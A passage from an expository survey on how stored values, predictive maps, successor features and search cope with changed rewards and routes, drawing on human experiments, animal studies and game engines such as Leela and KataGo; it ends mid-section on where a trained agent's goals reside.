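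The researchers prefer to explain this with a map that assumes every choice is equally likely. It gives the neglected path as much weight as the others, so a large reward there immediately raises the value of the choices that lead to it. In the six-state world, a learner that had chosen at random at state 4 passed policy revaluation for the same reason. When routes change, this map is as outdated as any other. Piray and Daw's default representation would make much the same predictions if its default choices were random and the learner did not correct the map.

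In the best-fitting version, the random-choice map stores predictions for only four final steps, and the learner also uses stored values. Musial and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters. Lower scores are better. The best version averaged 125.8 per participant, and a mixture of stored values and a planner with two learning rates averaged 130.9, each with a standard error of about 2.3. The researchers devised these models after their original ones failed, and they do not claim that the data settle the question.

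Response times give some further support to the predictive map. Participants took 552 milliseconds on average after route changes and about 600 or more after the other changes. A planner should not be quickest after route changes, when it has new routes to consider. With a stored map, neither the rewards nor the predictions at the start have changed, so the old choice still looks clearly best. However, someone repeating a stored action would also be quick, and in 2017 participants were slowest after route changes.

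The two studies differ in ways that may matter. The 2026 task had more states, so planning takes more computation, and the forced trips gave everyone the same early experience of every path. The researchers argue that their participants had little reason to start planning, because they never found out that their choices at the start were wrong. They propose giving people more relearning trips. A planner that learns routes slowly would improve with each trip from the middle of the path, but a learner with a stored map would not improve until it returned to the start.

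The near-total failure with new routes is also hard to reconcile with the explanations of partial success in 2017. Musial and colleagues point out that SR-Dyna and a map that tracks uncertainty should both have allowed some adjustment. People may use different methods in small and large tasks, but neither study varied task size.

### Was the map distilled from planning?

These experiments test what a person has stored but show little about how it got there. A map learned step by step from experience can contain the same entries as one compiled from a plan, and the two would then pass and fail the same tests.

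In the drinking study, participants chose well on their first free choices, after a single trip down each path. The one-step learning rule would need more trips to predict distant states. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* notes that researchers have often assumed this rule, although how people learn a predictive map remains unknown.

Musial and colleagues suggest several ways to build a map faster. Participants may have learned the one-step transitions, used them to plan, and then converted them into a map to save effort on later trips, which would be distillation. Two other explanations don't require planning. A learning rule that updates every earlier state on a path at once would also produce the map after one trip. So might a form of synaptic change in the hippocampus that links events up to six seconds apart, with replay covering longer gaps.

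A better test of distillation would keep people's experience the same and vary their opportunity to deliberate, for instance by giving some of them a distracting task during learning. If the predictive map comes from planning, the distracted group should do worse after reward changes as well, because it would lack a good map to apply the new rewards to. The test would have to separate this effect from ordinary inattention, perhaps by checking that both groups know equally well which state follows which.

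Finding out what people store after extensive practice would also require longer training. Participants in these studies learned each environment in a few dozen trials at most, whereas rats develop habits that survive devaluation after much longer training. The experiments changed the payments and routes, but not what participants wanted. A person who has lost interest in the reward might keep choosing the same path for reasons that none of these tests would detect.

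## Storing predictions separately from preferences

When an animal becomes thirsty, its preferences change, but its paths still lead to the same food and water. A stored value goes out of date because it combines the expected outcomes and the old preferences in one number. An agent can avoid this by storing a separate prediction for each outcome and applying its current preferences only when it chooses. A predictive map stores a prediction for every state, which takes a lot of storage. Some chess and Go engines, a model of dopamine and a machine-learning method called successor features store predictions for only the few outcomes that might matter.

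### Wins, draws and losses in Leela

AlphaZero's value head counts a draw as half a win. Leela Chess Zero did the same until July 2019, when its networks began to predict the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, as Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains. Lc0 is the engine that runs Leela's networks. With three probabilities, the user can decide what a draw is worth:

$$v=p_{\text{win}}-p_{\text{loss}}+d\,p_{\text{draw}}$$

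In ordinary chess, $d$ is 0. A position that leads to six wins, three draws and a loss in ten games is worth 0.5, the same as one that leads to five wins and five draws. In an Armageddon game, a draw counts as a win for Black, so $d$ is −1 for White. The first position is then worth 0.2 to White and the second 0, so the engine prefers the first without any retraining. Lc0's *Engine parameters* lists the value of a draw as an ordinary setting.

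Lc0 (2023) reports that in practice the setting had little effect on which openings Leela chose, and that Leela did poorly at Armageddon because White has only a slim chance of beating a strong engine from the starting position.

The policy head may be part of the reason. Changing how much a draw is worth does not change the move probabilities, so the search still looks first at moves that suit ordinary scoring. The Lc0 project gives a similar warning about a later feature that adjusts the three probabilities, and advises users to search at least 10,000 positions so that the search can overcome the old priors.

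The predictions also depend on the old preferences. Leela learned its probabilities mostly from games in which both sides played for the ordinary score. A player who must win would take more risks later in the game, so its chances of winning and losing would both differ from the stored ones. This is the problem of policy revaluation again. Search reduces it, because the program can find risky continuations within its tree, but the program still evaluates the positions at the end of each line with the old probabilities.

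Contempt, the 2023 feature, changes a prediction rather than a preference. The user enters the rating difference between the players, and Leela adjusts the win, draw and loss probabilities to match. The developers tested contempt in games where Leela starts without some of its pieces. It played reasonably without a rook and a knight but poorly without bishops. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) announced a fix for a bug that had weakened the effect in networks that predict more draws.

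In April 2020, Leela's networks gained another output, which predicts the number of moves left in the game. It helps the engine finish won games, which ChessBench's networks sometimes failed to do. When Leela's evaluation exceeds 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, the engine by default adds a bonus of up to 0.03 for moves that shorten the win. The bonus is small, so it mostly decides between moves that are otherwise about equally good.

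### Points and territory in KataGo

A game of Go produces a score as well as a winner. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, whose network predicts the winner, the difference in score and which player will own each point on the board.

The extra outputs were originally meant to speed up learning. The result of a game is a single noisy signal that doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, whereas ownership does. In training runs of about two days, a version without the score and ownership targets was rated 190 points lower than the full program and needed roughly 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

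The score prediction also enters the search. KataGo maximizes the sum of a utility for winning, which is 1 or −1, and a utility for the final score difference $x$:

$$u_{\text{score}}(x)=c\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here $b$ is the width of the board, $c$ sets how much points matter, and $x_0$ is the score the network predicts for the current position. On a full-size board with $c=0.5$, finishing five points above the prediction adds 0.08, worth as much as a rise of 4 percentage points in the chance of winning. Finishing 50 points above it adds 0.38, less than five times as much, so the program gains little by gambling on a huge victory. Because the curve bends, the average score is not enough to calculate the curve's expected value, so KataGo also predicts how much the score might vary.

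A user can change this balance without retraining. KataGo's example configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, has separate settings for the weight on winning, the weight on points and the number of wins that a draw is worth. Predicting ownership improves training and lets users see the predicted territory, but ownership does not enter the utility that Wu describes.

KataGo isn't a clean test of changing preferences after training, however, because Wu also included points in the utility during self-play. If someone set the weight on points to zero, the policy head would still have learned from searches whose utility included them.

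### A stored value for each need

Animals face a similar problem when they become hungry or thirsty. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, proposed that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, such as food or water. For type $i$, the learner has a value $V_i$ and its own prediction error:

$$\delta_i=r_i+\gamma V_i(s')-V_i(s),\qquad V_i(s)\leftarrow V_i(s)+\eta\,\delta_i$$

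When it has to choose, it combines the values using its current needs $m_i$ as weights:

$$V(s)=\sum_i m_i V_i(s)$$

Suppose one path has a stored food value of 4 and a water value of 1, and a second path has a food value of 1 and a water value of 3. A hungry animal with a food weight of 1 and a water weight of 0 values the paths at 4 and 1. If it eats until it is full and becomes thirsty, the weights swap, and the same stored numbers give values of 1 and 3. The animal now prefers the second path, without having travelled either one again.

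Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested rats in a bodily state they had never experienced. As Millidge and colleagues describe the experiment, the appearance of one lever signaled that a pleasant sugar solution would be delivered into the rats' mouths, and the appearance of another signaled an extremely salty solution that rats dislike. The researchers then injected the rats with the drugs aldosterone and furosemide, which mimic severe salt deprivation. The rats had never been short of salt, yet they immediately approached the lever that had signaled the salty solution.

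A single cached value cannot explain this, because it would stay negative until the rat tasted the salt again and found it rewarding. Suppose instead that the rat stores the value of salt separately from its prediction that the lever leads to, for example, 1 unit of salt. If the drugs change the value of salt from −1 to 1, the value of the lever also changes from −1 to 1 at once.

Planning would also explain the result, and so would a predictive map, because the routes to salt had not changed. Millidge and colleagues prefer separate values because these are simpler to compute and fit the anatomy of the basal ganglia. They also note that fruit flies, which have no cortex, adjust their behavior to their needs. These are reasons to take the model seriously, but the rats' choices alone do not favor it over the other two explanations.

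The model also assumes that the rats learned how much salt to expect while they had no use for it. Millidge and colleagues justify this by salt's importance to the body, and suppose that animals have a built-in value for it. Other experiments suggest that need affects learning. Fish, for example, later prefer a stimulus they met while hungry to an equally palatable one they met while full. The researchers therefore added a version in which the current need multiplies each prediction error. In that version, a rat with a weight of zero on salt would learn nothing about it, so the two versions make different predictions about which outcomes an animal can suddenly start to want.

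### Dopamine neurons and types of reward

If the brain learns a value for each type of reward, some dopamine neurons should respond more to one type than to another. Millidge and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in a monkey that saw pictures predicting different amounts of juice or banana. The monkey's earlier choices had shown how much it valued each amount.

Every neuron's activity increased with the value of the reward, as standard theory predicts. In seven neurons, how strongly it increased also depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. At the researchers' significance level, about one neuron in 19 would show this dependence by chance, and none of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data produced as many as seven.

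A second result is harder to reconcile with a single reward signal. The largest amounts of juice and banana were the monkey's two favorite rewards, so neurons that responded strongly to one should have responded strongly to the other. But across the 19 neurons, the correlation between the two responses was close to zero.

Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two types of reward. In a simulated network, Millidge and colleagues showed that mixed errors were enough to learn the correct separate values. They also found that responses to particular pictures explained the data less well than responses to types of reward. Still, the recordings come from one monkey, and the researchers call their analysis preliminary.

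The monkey's needs did not change during the test, so these recordings provide evidence about whether the brain learns separate values, but not about whether it weights them by need. An experiment with rats provides evidence about the weighting. The rats pressed one lever for food and another for sucrose, and the experimenters then let them eat their fill of one reward. When the lever for that reward next appeared, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rose less, even on the first trial, before the lever had delivered the reward again. A single cached value would not yet have changed. Planning or a predictive map could also produce this signal.

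### Fewer numbers than a map

Separate values compress the successor representation, or predictive map. Each value is a row of the map multiplied by one type of reward and summed, so the agent stores a few totals instead of the whole row. Millidge and colleagues compared the two in a room of 36 squares with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time. The separate values took 108 numbers, compared with 1,296 for the map. Both agents adapted about equally well when a different object became valuable, and both did better than an agent with a single value per square.

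The compression has a drawback that this task did not test. If a new kind of reward appeared on a square where nothing valuable had been, the agent with a map could look up how often it expected to visit that square, while the agent with three values would have to learn a fourth.

Both agents can also fail policy revaluation, because their predictions are based on the choices they made while learning. If a thirsty animal would now turn left where it used to turn right, its stored water value is too low.

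### Successor features and generalized policy improvement

A partial remedy is to store the predictions of several policies. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes each step with a list of features $\boldsymbol\phi$, such as the number of coins and gems the agent picks up. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r=\boldsymbol\phi^{\top}\mathbf w$. The weights $\mathbf w$ specify the task, and *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes them as preferences for the features.

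The successor features of an action are the discounted totals of each feature that the agent can expect after taking it and then following policy $\pi$:

$$\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\boldsymbol\phi_{t+1}\,\middle|\,s_0=s,a_0=a\right],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi}(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf w$$

Successor features are the same as the successor representation when each state has its own feature, and the agent can learn both from experience in the same way. It can find the reward weights separately with an ordinary regression of the rewards it receives on the features it observes.

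An agent that has solved several tasks has a policy $\pi_i$ and successor features for each. When the weights change, it evaluates all of its old policies with the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(s)\in\arg\max_a\max_i\;\boldsymbol\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^{\top}\mathbf w$$

Barreto and colleagues call this generalized policy improvement. The agent makes the comparison again in every state, so it can follow one old policy for part of a route and another for the rest. It can therefore do better than any single policy it has stored. If no stored value is wrong by more than $\epsilon$, the new policy satisfies

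$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)\ge\max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With exact predictions, the agent does at least as well as the best of its old policies from every state, before it has learned anything in the new task. It may still not find the best possible policy.

In one test, a simulated agent moved through four rooms and picked up objects of three classes on its way to a goal. The rewards for the classes changed every 20,000 steps, creating a sequence of 250 tasks. An agent using successor features earned on average more than twice as much reward as one that reused old policies by another method, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning.

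In another test, the agent controlled a simulated arm with two joints. It trained on reaching four targets, and its performance also improved on eight others for which it had no dedicated policies. However, its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so its designers had already given it the quantities that defined the other eight rewards.

### When the best route is missing

A small example shows what the guarantee leaves out. An agent has learned one policy for collecting coins and another for collecting gems. It starts in a room with three doors. Door 1 leads to 10 coins and door 2 to 10 gems. Door 3 leads to a hall with three exits, which lead to 9 coins, to 9 gems, or to 8 coins and 8 gems. For simplicity, the example ignores discounting.

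The coin policy takes door 1, and if it were in the hall, it would take the exit with 9 coins. The gem policy takes door 2, and in the hall it would take the exit with 9 gems. Neither policy ever takes the exit with 8 coins and 8 gems. The agent's preferences then change, giving coins and gems a weight of 0.5 each.

| First step | Coin policy predicts (coins, gems) | Gem policy predicts (coins, gems) | Best stored value | Best possible value |
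|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Door 2 | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 5 | 5 |
| Door 3 | (9, 0) | (0, 9) | 4.5 | 8 |

Generalized policy improvement picks door 1 or door 2 and earns 5, although 8 was available. This meets its guarantee of earning at least as much as either old policy would have. The agent's preferences are specified exactly, and each prediction is correct for the policy it describes. The agent misses the 8 because it has no prediction for a policy that would make a different choice in the hall.

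The failure depends on the second choice. If door 3 led straight to 8 coins and 8 gems, both policies would predict (8, 8) for it, because no choices would remain, and the agent would take it. The agent would also find the right exit immediately if it were placed in the hall. With this method, the agent reconsiders its next action but relies on old policies for all later ones, as in a search of depth one.

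Barreto and colleagues also proved a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy:

$$Q^{*}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\lVert\mathbf w-\mathbf w_j\rVert+\epsilon\right)$$

The bound is smaller when the new weights are close to those of a task the agent has already solved. Here the longest feature vector has length $\phi_{\max}=11.3$, and the new weights are 0.71 from either old set. With $\gamma=0.9$, the bound allows a loss of 160, while the actual loss is at most 3. The bound confirms that similar tasks should transfer well, but it is far too loose to show whether a particular set of policies is good enough.

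In the example, storing a third policy, trained on equal weights, ensures that one of the stored policies is best for any non-negative weights that add up to 1. Door 1 is best when the weight on coins is above 0.8, door 2 when it is below 0.2, and the mixed route in between. *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis* and *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) address how to choose which policies to store when there are more features.

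Some preferences cannot be written as weights on the available features. Suppose a robot's only feature is temperature and it should stay near 20 degrees. A room that is always at 20 and a room that alternates between 10 and 30 have the same average, so any weight on temperature gives them nearly the same value. Adding the square of the temperature as a feature would solve this, but the designer would have to anticipate the need for it.

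Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, instead store how often the agent can expect to meet each value of a feature. The agent can then apply any reward function to those values, but must store more. In their experiments, this worked better than ordinary successor features even when the rewards were weighted sums. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) keeps the weighted sum and extends the guarantee to rewards that fit it only approximately, with a possible loss that grows with the size of the mismatch.

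### Giving the network its goal as an input

Another approach is to give the network its goal as an input, as goal-conditioned policies do. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators, which learn $V(s,g)$ instead of $V(s)$, where $g$ describes the goal.

KataGo uses this method for one part of its objective. In Go, the second player receives extra points called komi, usually 7.5, so the first player must lead by more than that to win. KataGo's network takes komi as an input, and Wu varied it during training, mostly around 7 but much more widely in 5% of games. When komi changes, the move probabilities and predicted results can change immediately. Leela's setting for the worth of a draw, by contrast, affects only how the search uses the value output.

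KataGo handles differences in strength in the same way. According to the forum post *KataGo new run* (2020), one side searched less than the other in some training games, and the network received an input marking the stronger side. In a real game, the user can set this input without changing the search length, and the policy, score and winning chances all adjust. The 2023 version of Leela adjusts only the win, draw and loss probabilities.

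A network with a goal input does well on a new goal only if it generalizes from the goals it was trained on. In the example with three doors, a network trained on just two goals, coins alone and gems alone, might average what it had learned and choose door 1 or door 2, or it might do something worse. Generalized policy improvement guarantees 5 if its predictions are exact. But a network that had also trained on many mixtures of coins and gems could learn to take door 3, without evaluating a growing list of stored policies at each step. Barreto and colleagues note that the two approaches overlap, since the highest value among the stored policies is itself a function of the state, the action and the weights.

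Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier proposed in 2021, combine a goal input with a predictive map. The designer does not choose features or tasks in advance. A code $z$, which is a list of numbers, stands for a policy $\pi_z$, and two networks $F$ and $B$ together approximate the map for that policy. In a small world with a finite number of states, the idea is

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')$$

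The value of an action is the map multiplied by the rewards. If one sets $z=\sum_{s'}B(s')R(s')$, the sum over states disappears:

$$Q^{\pi_z}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')R(s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$$

During training, the agent draws codes at random and, without using any rewards, trains each $\pi_z$ to choose the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$. When someone later specifies a reward, the agent computes the code from a sample of states and their rewards, then follows the policy for that code. If the approximation were exact, this policy would be optimal for any reward. In the example with three doors, equal weights on coins and gems would have their own code, and the policy for that code would take door 3 and then the mixed exit. A code of limited length cannot distinguish every possible reward, so the policies of a real system are only approximately optimal.

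In 2025, Andrea Tirinzoni and colleagues at Meta applied the method to a simulated humanoid. They trained a controller, Meta Motivo, without task rewards, using recordings of human movement to make its own movements more humanlike. They then tested it on rewards, target poses and movements to follow, with no further training for each one. They report that it was competitive with methods trained separately for each task and better than other methods that train without task rewards. The recordings probably account for part of this success, because they steer the stored policies towards movements that people make. A reward that called for a very different way of moving would be a harder test.

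## Searching with outdated policies and values

Many game programs search before every move, which gives them a chance to detect outdated policies and values. But the stored policy guides which moves the search examines, and the stored values are used to evaluate the positions where its simulations stop. If the agent learned both before a change, the old policy delays the discovery of a better move, and the old values can hide that the move is better even after the search examines it.

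### How long an old policy delays a move

Suppose a search is choosing between two moves, and the policy head gives the first a probability of 0.99 and the second 0.01. Under PUCT, AlphaZero's selection rule, each move's score is its average value plus a bonus proportional to its probability. After $n$ visits, all to the first move, the second move's bonus is $0.01c\sqrt{n}$ and the first's is $0.99c\sqrt{n}/(1+n)$, where $c$ is the exploration constant. If the two moves have equal values, the search first tries the second move after 99 visits, whatever $c$ is.

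The values will often differ, because the old value head tends to favor the same move as the old policy. If the first move has a stale advantage of 0.1, the second has to wait until

$$0.01\,c\sqrt{n}>0.1+0.99\,c\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n}$$

With $c=1$, this takes 260 visits. Halving $c$ raises the number to 581. The table shows other cases with $c=1$.

| Stored probability of the second move | Stale value advantage of the first move | Visits before the search tries the second move |
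|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 99 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 260 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | about 2,700 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 999 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 11,900 |

The rest of the search depends on the value returned by the first visit to the second move. If that simulation reaches the part of the world that has changed and returns a value 0.3 higher than the first move's, the second move gets all the remaining visits. In a search of 800 simulations, it finishes with 540 visits to the first move's 260, so the program plays it. If the simulation stops earlier and the old value head still rates the second move 0.1 below the first, the second move gets only one more visit and finishes with 2 out of 800.

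### Mazes with the gaps moved

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, measured how well search works with outdated caches. Their agents learned to cross an 8-by-8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, through two horizontal walls with one gap each. The gaps were at opposite ends in training, and the researchers moved one or both for the test. Moving both inverted the maze, so the old route was wrong at each wall.

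The agents searched with a correct model of the new maze, but the network's only input was the agent's coordinates, so it could not detect that the gaps had moved. Any adaptation had to come from the search. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, discounted by 0.95 per step. An agent that walked into a wall stayed where it was, without a penalty.

Standard AlphaZero search did poorly on the inverted mazes, and larger search budgets did not help much. A version that ignored the policy head did better in some of the other mazes but remained far behind the researchers' modified search, which solved all of them even with small budgets. The researchers tuned the exploration constant for both standard versions, so a badly chosen constant does not explain the poor results.

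Since the version without the policy head also failed, outdated values must have been enough to cause trouble. In Tamassia and Böhmer's explanation, the square in front of a closed gap keeps its high value from training. When the search simulates walking into the wall, the agent stays on the same square and the value is discounted by only one step. If the new route is ten steps longer than the old one, a simulated path would have to hit the wall more than ten times before the detour looked better. In practice it takes even more hits, because the squares along the detour have outdated values too.

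Extra-Deep Planning modifies the search in three ways. It sets the exploration constant to 0, so it always follows the highest value and the policy head has no influence on its path. It keeps the useful part of the search tree from one move to the next instead of starting again. It also blocks loops by deleting any simulated move that returns to a square already on the path.

The researchers removed these changes one at a time on the two inverted mazes:

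- Without loop blocking, performance fell to almost zero at every search budget.
- Without tree reuse, performance dropped clearly, though less with larger budgets.
- With exploration restored, performance dropped at small budgets and recovered at larger ones.

In a further test, the search had an unusually large tree of 512 positions. Without loop blocking, its simulations still stayed around the old gap and never went past the wall. With loop blocking, the search reached the goal several times.

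Following outdated values greedily helps because the search goes deep quickly and soon reaches the place where the values are wrong. Loop blocking then forces it to look elsewhere. A search that explores evenly spreads its simulations over many short paths, which might all stop before getting that far.

The mazes were small and deterministic, and the researchers do not claim that the method would work as well in larger or unpredictable worlds. The routes changed but the goal stayed in the same corner, so the old values still reflected the reward's location. An agent would not have this advantage if its goal had changed.

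### Reversing the winning condition

Reversing a board game's winning condition comes closer to a change of goal. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. Misère Hex has the same moves, but a player who makes the connection loses. In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero-style networks on each game for 20 hours, then had the Hex network play Misère Hex with 800 simulations per move. It won none of its 300 games against the network trained on Misère Hex.

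The search used the new rules, so it scored finished games correctly. But on a board of 121 cells, few simulations reach the end of the game until late in play, and the old network evaluated the positions where the others stopped. It would have rated a position highly for being close to connecting, which was now a reason to avoid it.

This result has several possible causes. The researchers transferred both heads together, so the experiment does not show how much damage each did. They also did not test search without a network, so it is unclear whether the old network was worse than none. A network can also score zero when the goal stays the same, since one trained on a 19-by-19 board won no games of ordinary Hex on the 11-by-11 board. The Misère test, however, kept the board and the moves the same.

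Reversing the sign of the value head would probably not have solved the problem. The old values predict who will connect when both players are trying to connect, but in Misère Hex both are trying to avoid it. As in policy revaluation, the prediction depends on later moves, and a new goal changes those moves.

After 20 more hours of training on Misère Hex, the same network won 98% of its games against the one that had trained only on Misère Hex. When the researchers reset the final layers before the two heads and then retrained the network, it won 93%, so much of the useful knowledge was probably in the layers that both heads share. A network that started from 19-by-19 Hex, however, won only 3% after the same extra training. Networks trained on Diagonal Hex, which counts only diagonal connections, often remained weak at ordinary Hex even after retraining. Soemers and colleagues suggest that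 the value head may be partly responsible, because ties are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex but impossible in Hex.

### One reward that drops

A cleaner test changes only one reward. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapts the neuroscientists' revaluation experiments for machines. The agent can finish at T1, for a reward of 4, or at T2, on the opposite side of the world, for a reward of 2. It trains until its stored results settle. The reward at T1 then drops to 1, and the agent trains only in a small area around T1 that it cannot leave. Finally, it starts from the middle and should go to T2.

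The LoCA regret measures how much further training the agent needs before it adapts to a local change in its environment. A regret of 2,000 is equivalent to failing every test for the first 2,000 training steps, and a regret of 0 means that the agent passes every test from the start. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) uses a simpler version of the setup and specifies that the agent receives no signal that the task has changed.

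In a small grid world, a planner that recomputed all its values from its model had zero regret, even when it had learned the model slowly. Q-learning, which has no model, had a regret of about 39,500. Planning with a model that predicted one step ahead gave a regret of about 1,700, but with a model that predicted the state five steps ahead under the agent's usual choices, regret was 34,800. The five-step model is close to a predictive map, and it was nearly as slow to adapt as Q-learning because its predictions assumed the old choices.

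The researchers also tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. T1 was at the top and T2 at the bottom, where the car had to come almost to rest. MuZero's best regret was 2,240, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a method that learns action values without a model. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa, but an ideal planner would have adapted immediately. Doubling the simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference.

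The length of the task is a likely reason. Reaching either end took 80 to 120 steps, and a search adds about one position to its tree per simulation. Even if all 50 simulations had extended a single path, it would have stopped short of both ends, so the comparison between them would have depended on the stored value. MuZero's policy may also have contributed. When the researchers mixed less random noise into the policy's probabilities at the root, the regret rose to 5,930. This evidence is weak, because the regret also rose, to 4,350, with more noise than the best setting, and noise affects training as well as search. Van Seijen and colleagues suspect the parts of MuZero that depend on its old policy, including the stored value, but say they need more experiments to be sure.

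The comparison with Sarsa is also limited evidence about planning. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) argues that a regret above 0 establishes only that an agent has failed to adapt from local experience. The size of the regret depends on how fast the agent relearns once it can travel everywhere, and good generalization can speed up relearning without any planning.

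### When a shallow search keeps the old goal

In SAVE, the method of Hamrick and colleagues, a simulation's return is the rewards along the way plus the stored value of the position where the simulation stopped. MuZero's value target for Atari games has the same form. If a simulation encounters no reward, its return is just the stored value. A search made up of such simulations compares old estimates of different positions, so it favors positions that lead to the rewards included in those estimates.

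Suppose an agent is in a corridor, ten steps from T1 on its left and ten steps from T2 on its right, and $\gamma$ is 0.97. T1's reward has dropped from 4 to 1. The agent has relearned the values of the three squares nearest T1, which it cannot leave once it enters. All its other values date from before the change. Going to T1 is now worth 0.76 and going to T2 is worth 1.52, so the agent should go right.

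If the agent searches every five-step path, it finds no rewards. The position five steps to the left has a stored value of 3.54, which discounting reduces to 3.04. The best path to the right is worth only 2.24, because the old value there is based on the agent turning round and walking back to T1. The agent therefore chooses left, as it would have done from the stored values without searching.

Searching ten steps ahead finds both true rewards, but the agent still makes the wrong choice. One simulated path goes left, turns back now and then, and stops just outside the relearned squares. The stored value there still reflects a reward that no longer exists. It is 3.65, or 2.69 after discounting, which is more than the 1.52 from T2. The agent chooses T2 only when it searches at least 29 steps ahead, because discounting then reduces the old value below 1.52.

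Blocking loops shortens this to 16 steps. A 16-step path to the left from anywhere between the start and T2 then has to end at T1 or in the relearned squares, so the search can no longer stop among the inflated values.

An increase in reward is easier to handle. Suppose T1's reward were still 4, T2's had risen from 2 to 8, and the agent had relearned the values of the three squares nearest T2. A seven-step search would be enough, because one path that ends at an up-to-date value of 7.53 beats all the others. A search that picks the best path needs to find only one path to an increased reward, but to stop heading for a reduced one, it has to replace every inflated value it could still reach or look so far ahead that discounting removes their advantage.

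These searches examine every path, so they don't use a policy head. In an AlphaZero-style search, a low stored probability can also keep the simulations away from T2, as in the example with two moves. Engines such as Leela can apply a new value for draws at every position they evaluate, so they don't have to use the old weight on draws, but they still use the old predictions.

### People who plan a few steps ahead

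People also seem to combine a short search with stored values. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this strategy "plan-until-habit". In its simplest form, a person simulates one step and takes the rest from values learned earlier:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{habit}}(s',a')\right]$$

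Thirty students did a three-stage task. Their first choice led to one of two middle states, and their second choice led from there to one of four end states. Each choice had a common result, with a probability of 0.7, and a rare one. Only one end state held a reward at any time, and the reward moved to another after about five trials. The routes stayed the same, so stored values were often out of date while knowledge of the routes was not.

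The three strategies lead to different first choices after a rewarded trial. If the second step was a rare one, the rewarded end state is easier to reach from the other middle state. A full planner therefore aims for that other state, but a person who plans only one step returns to the middle state that came before the reward.

| First step | Second step | Full planning | One step, then stored values | Stored values only |
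|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common | Rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare | Common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare | Rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Half the participants had two seconds for each choice and half had 0.7 seconds. Both groups showed signs of full planning, and these were stronger in the two-second group. The 0.7-second group also showed the plan-until-habit pattern after both rewarded and unrewarded trials. The two-second group showed that pattern reliably only after unrewarded trials. The difference between the groups in this pattern was reliable only after rewarded trials.

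In both groups, the best-fitting model of the first choice mixed full planning with plan-until-habit and gave no weight to stored values alone. People under time pressure relied more on plan-until-habit. Those who relied more on it at the first stage also tended to rely more on stored values at the second.

Keramati and colleagues could also rule out a planner that looks one step ahead and stops. The middle states never contained a reward, so such a planner would have been indifferent between the two first choices, but people were not. They must have used stored information about how good each middle state was. Each group had only 15 people, so the size of the time-pressure effect is uncertain. The task also did not test what people do when a familiar goal permanently loses its value.

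Practice could make people more or less likely to rely on old values. In the model of *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, as in Daw and colleagues' theory, experience makes stored values more reliable, but the agent shifts away from search gradually, building a shallower tree as it gains experience. Such an agent would be most vulnerable to an unexpected change after long practice in a stable world. However, *Approximate planning in spatial search* cites studies of chess and the game Four in a Row in which more expert players search more deeply.

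Neither finding shows how far ahead people plan once their stored values have become wrong. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that people adjusted their planning depth to the problem, but it used a task where nothing changed. It leaves tasks with changing rewards and routes to future studies.

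## Where a trained agent's goals come to reside

An agent that has learned the six-state world starts in state 1, and its goal seems to be the reward in state 5. Its choice could come from a stored action, a stored value, a preference applied to a predictive map, or a search. Changing its goal requires knowing which part of the agent to alter.

### Five candidates and how to test for them

The goal may exist only in the agent's action tendencies. An observer can describe such an agent as seeking the reward in state 5, but no part of the agent represents that reward. Its behavior will change only if its action probabilities change.

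If an agent's goal lies in its value estimates, it chooses between states by comparing those estimates. When it values state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 1, overwriting the 10 with a 0 sends it to state 2. The same edit to the critic of an actor-critic agent changes behavior only if training continues, because the actor chooses without using the critic.

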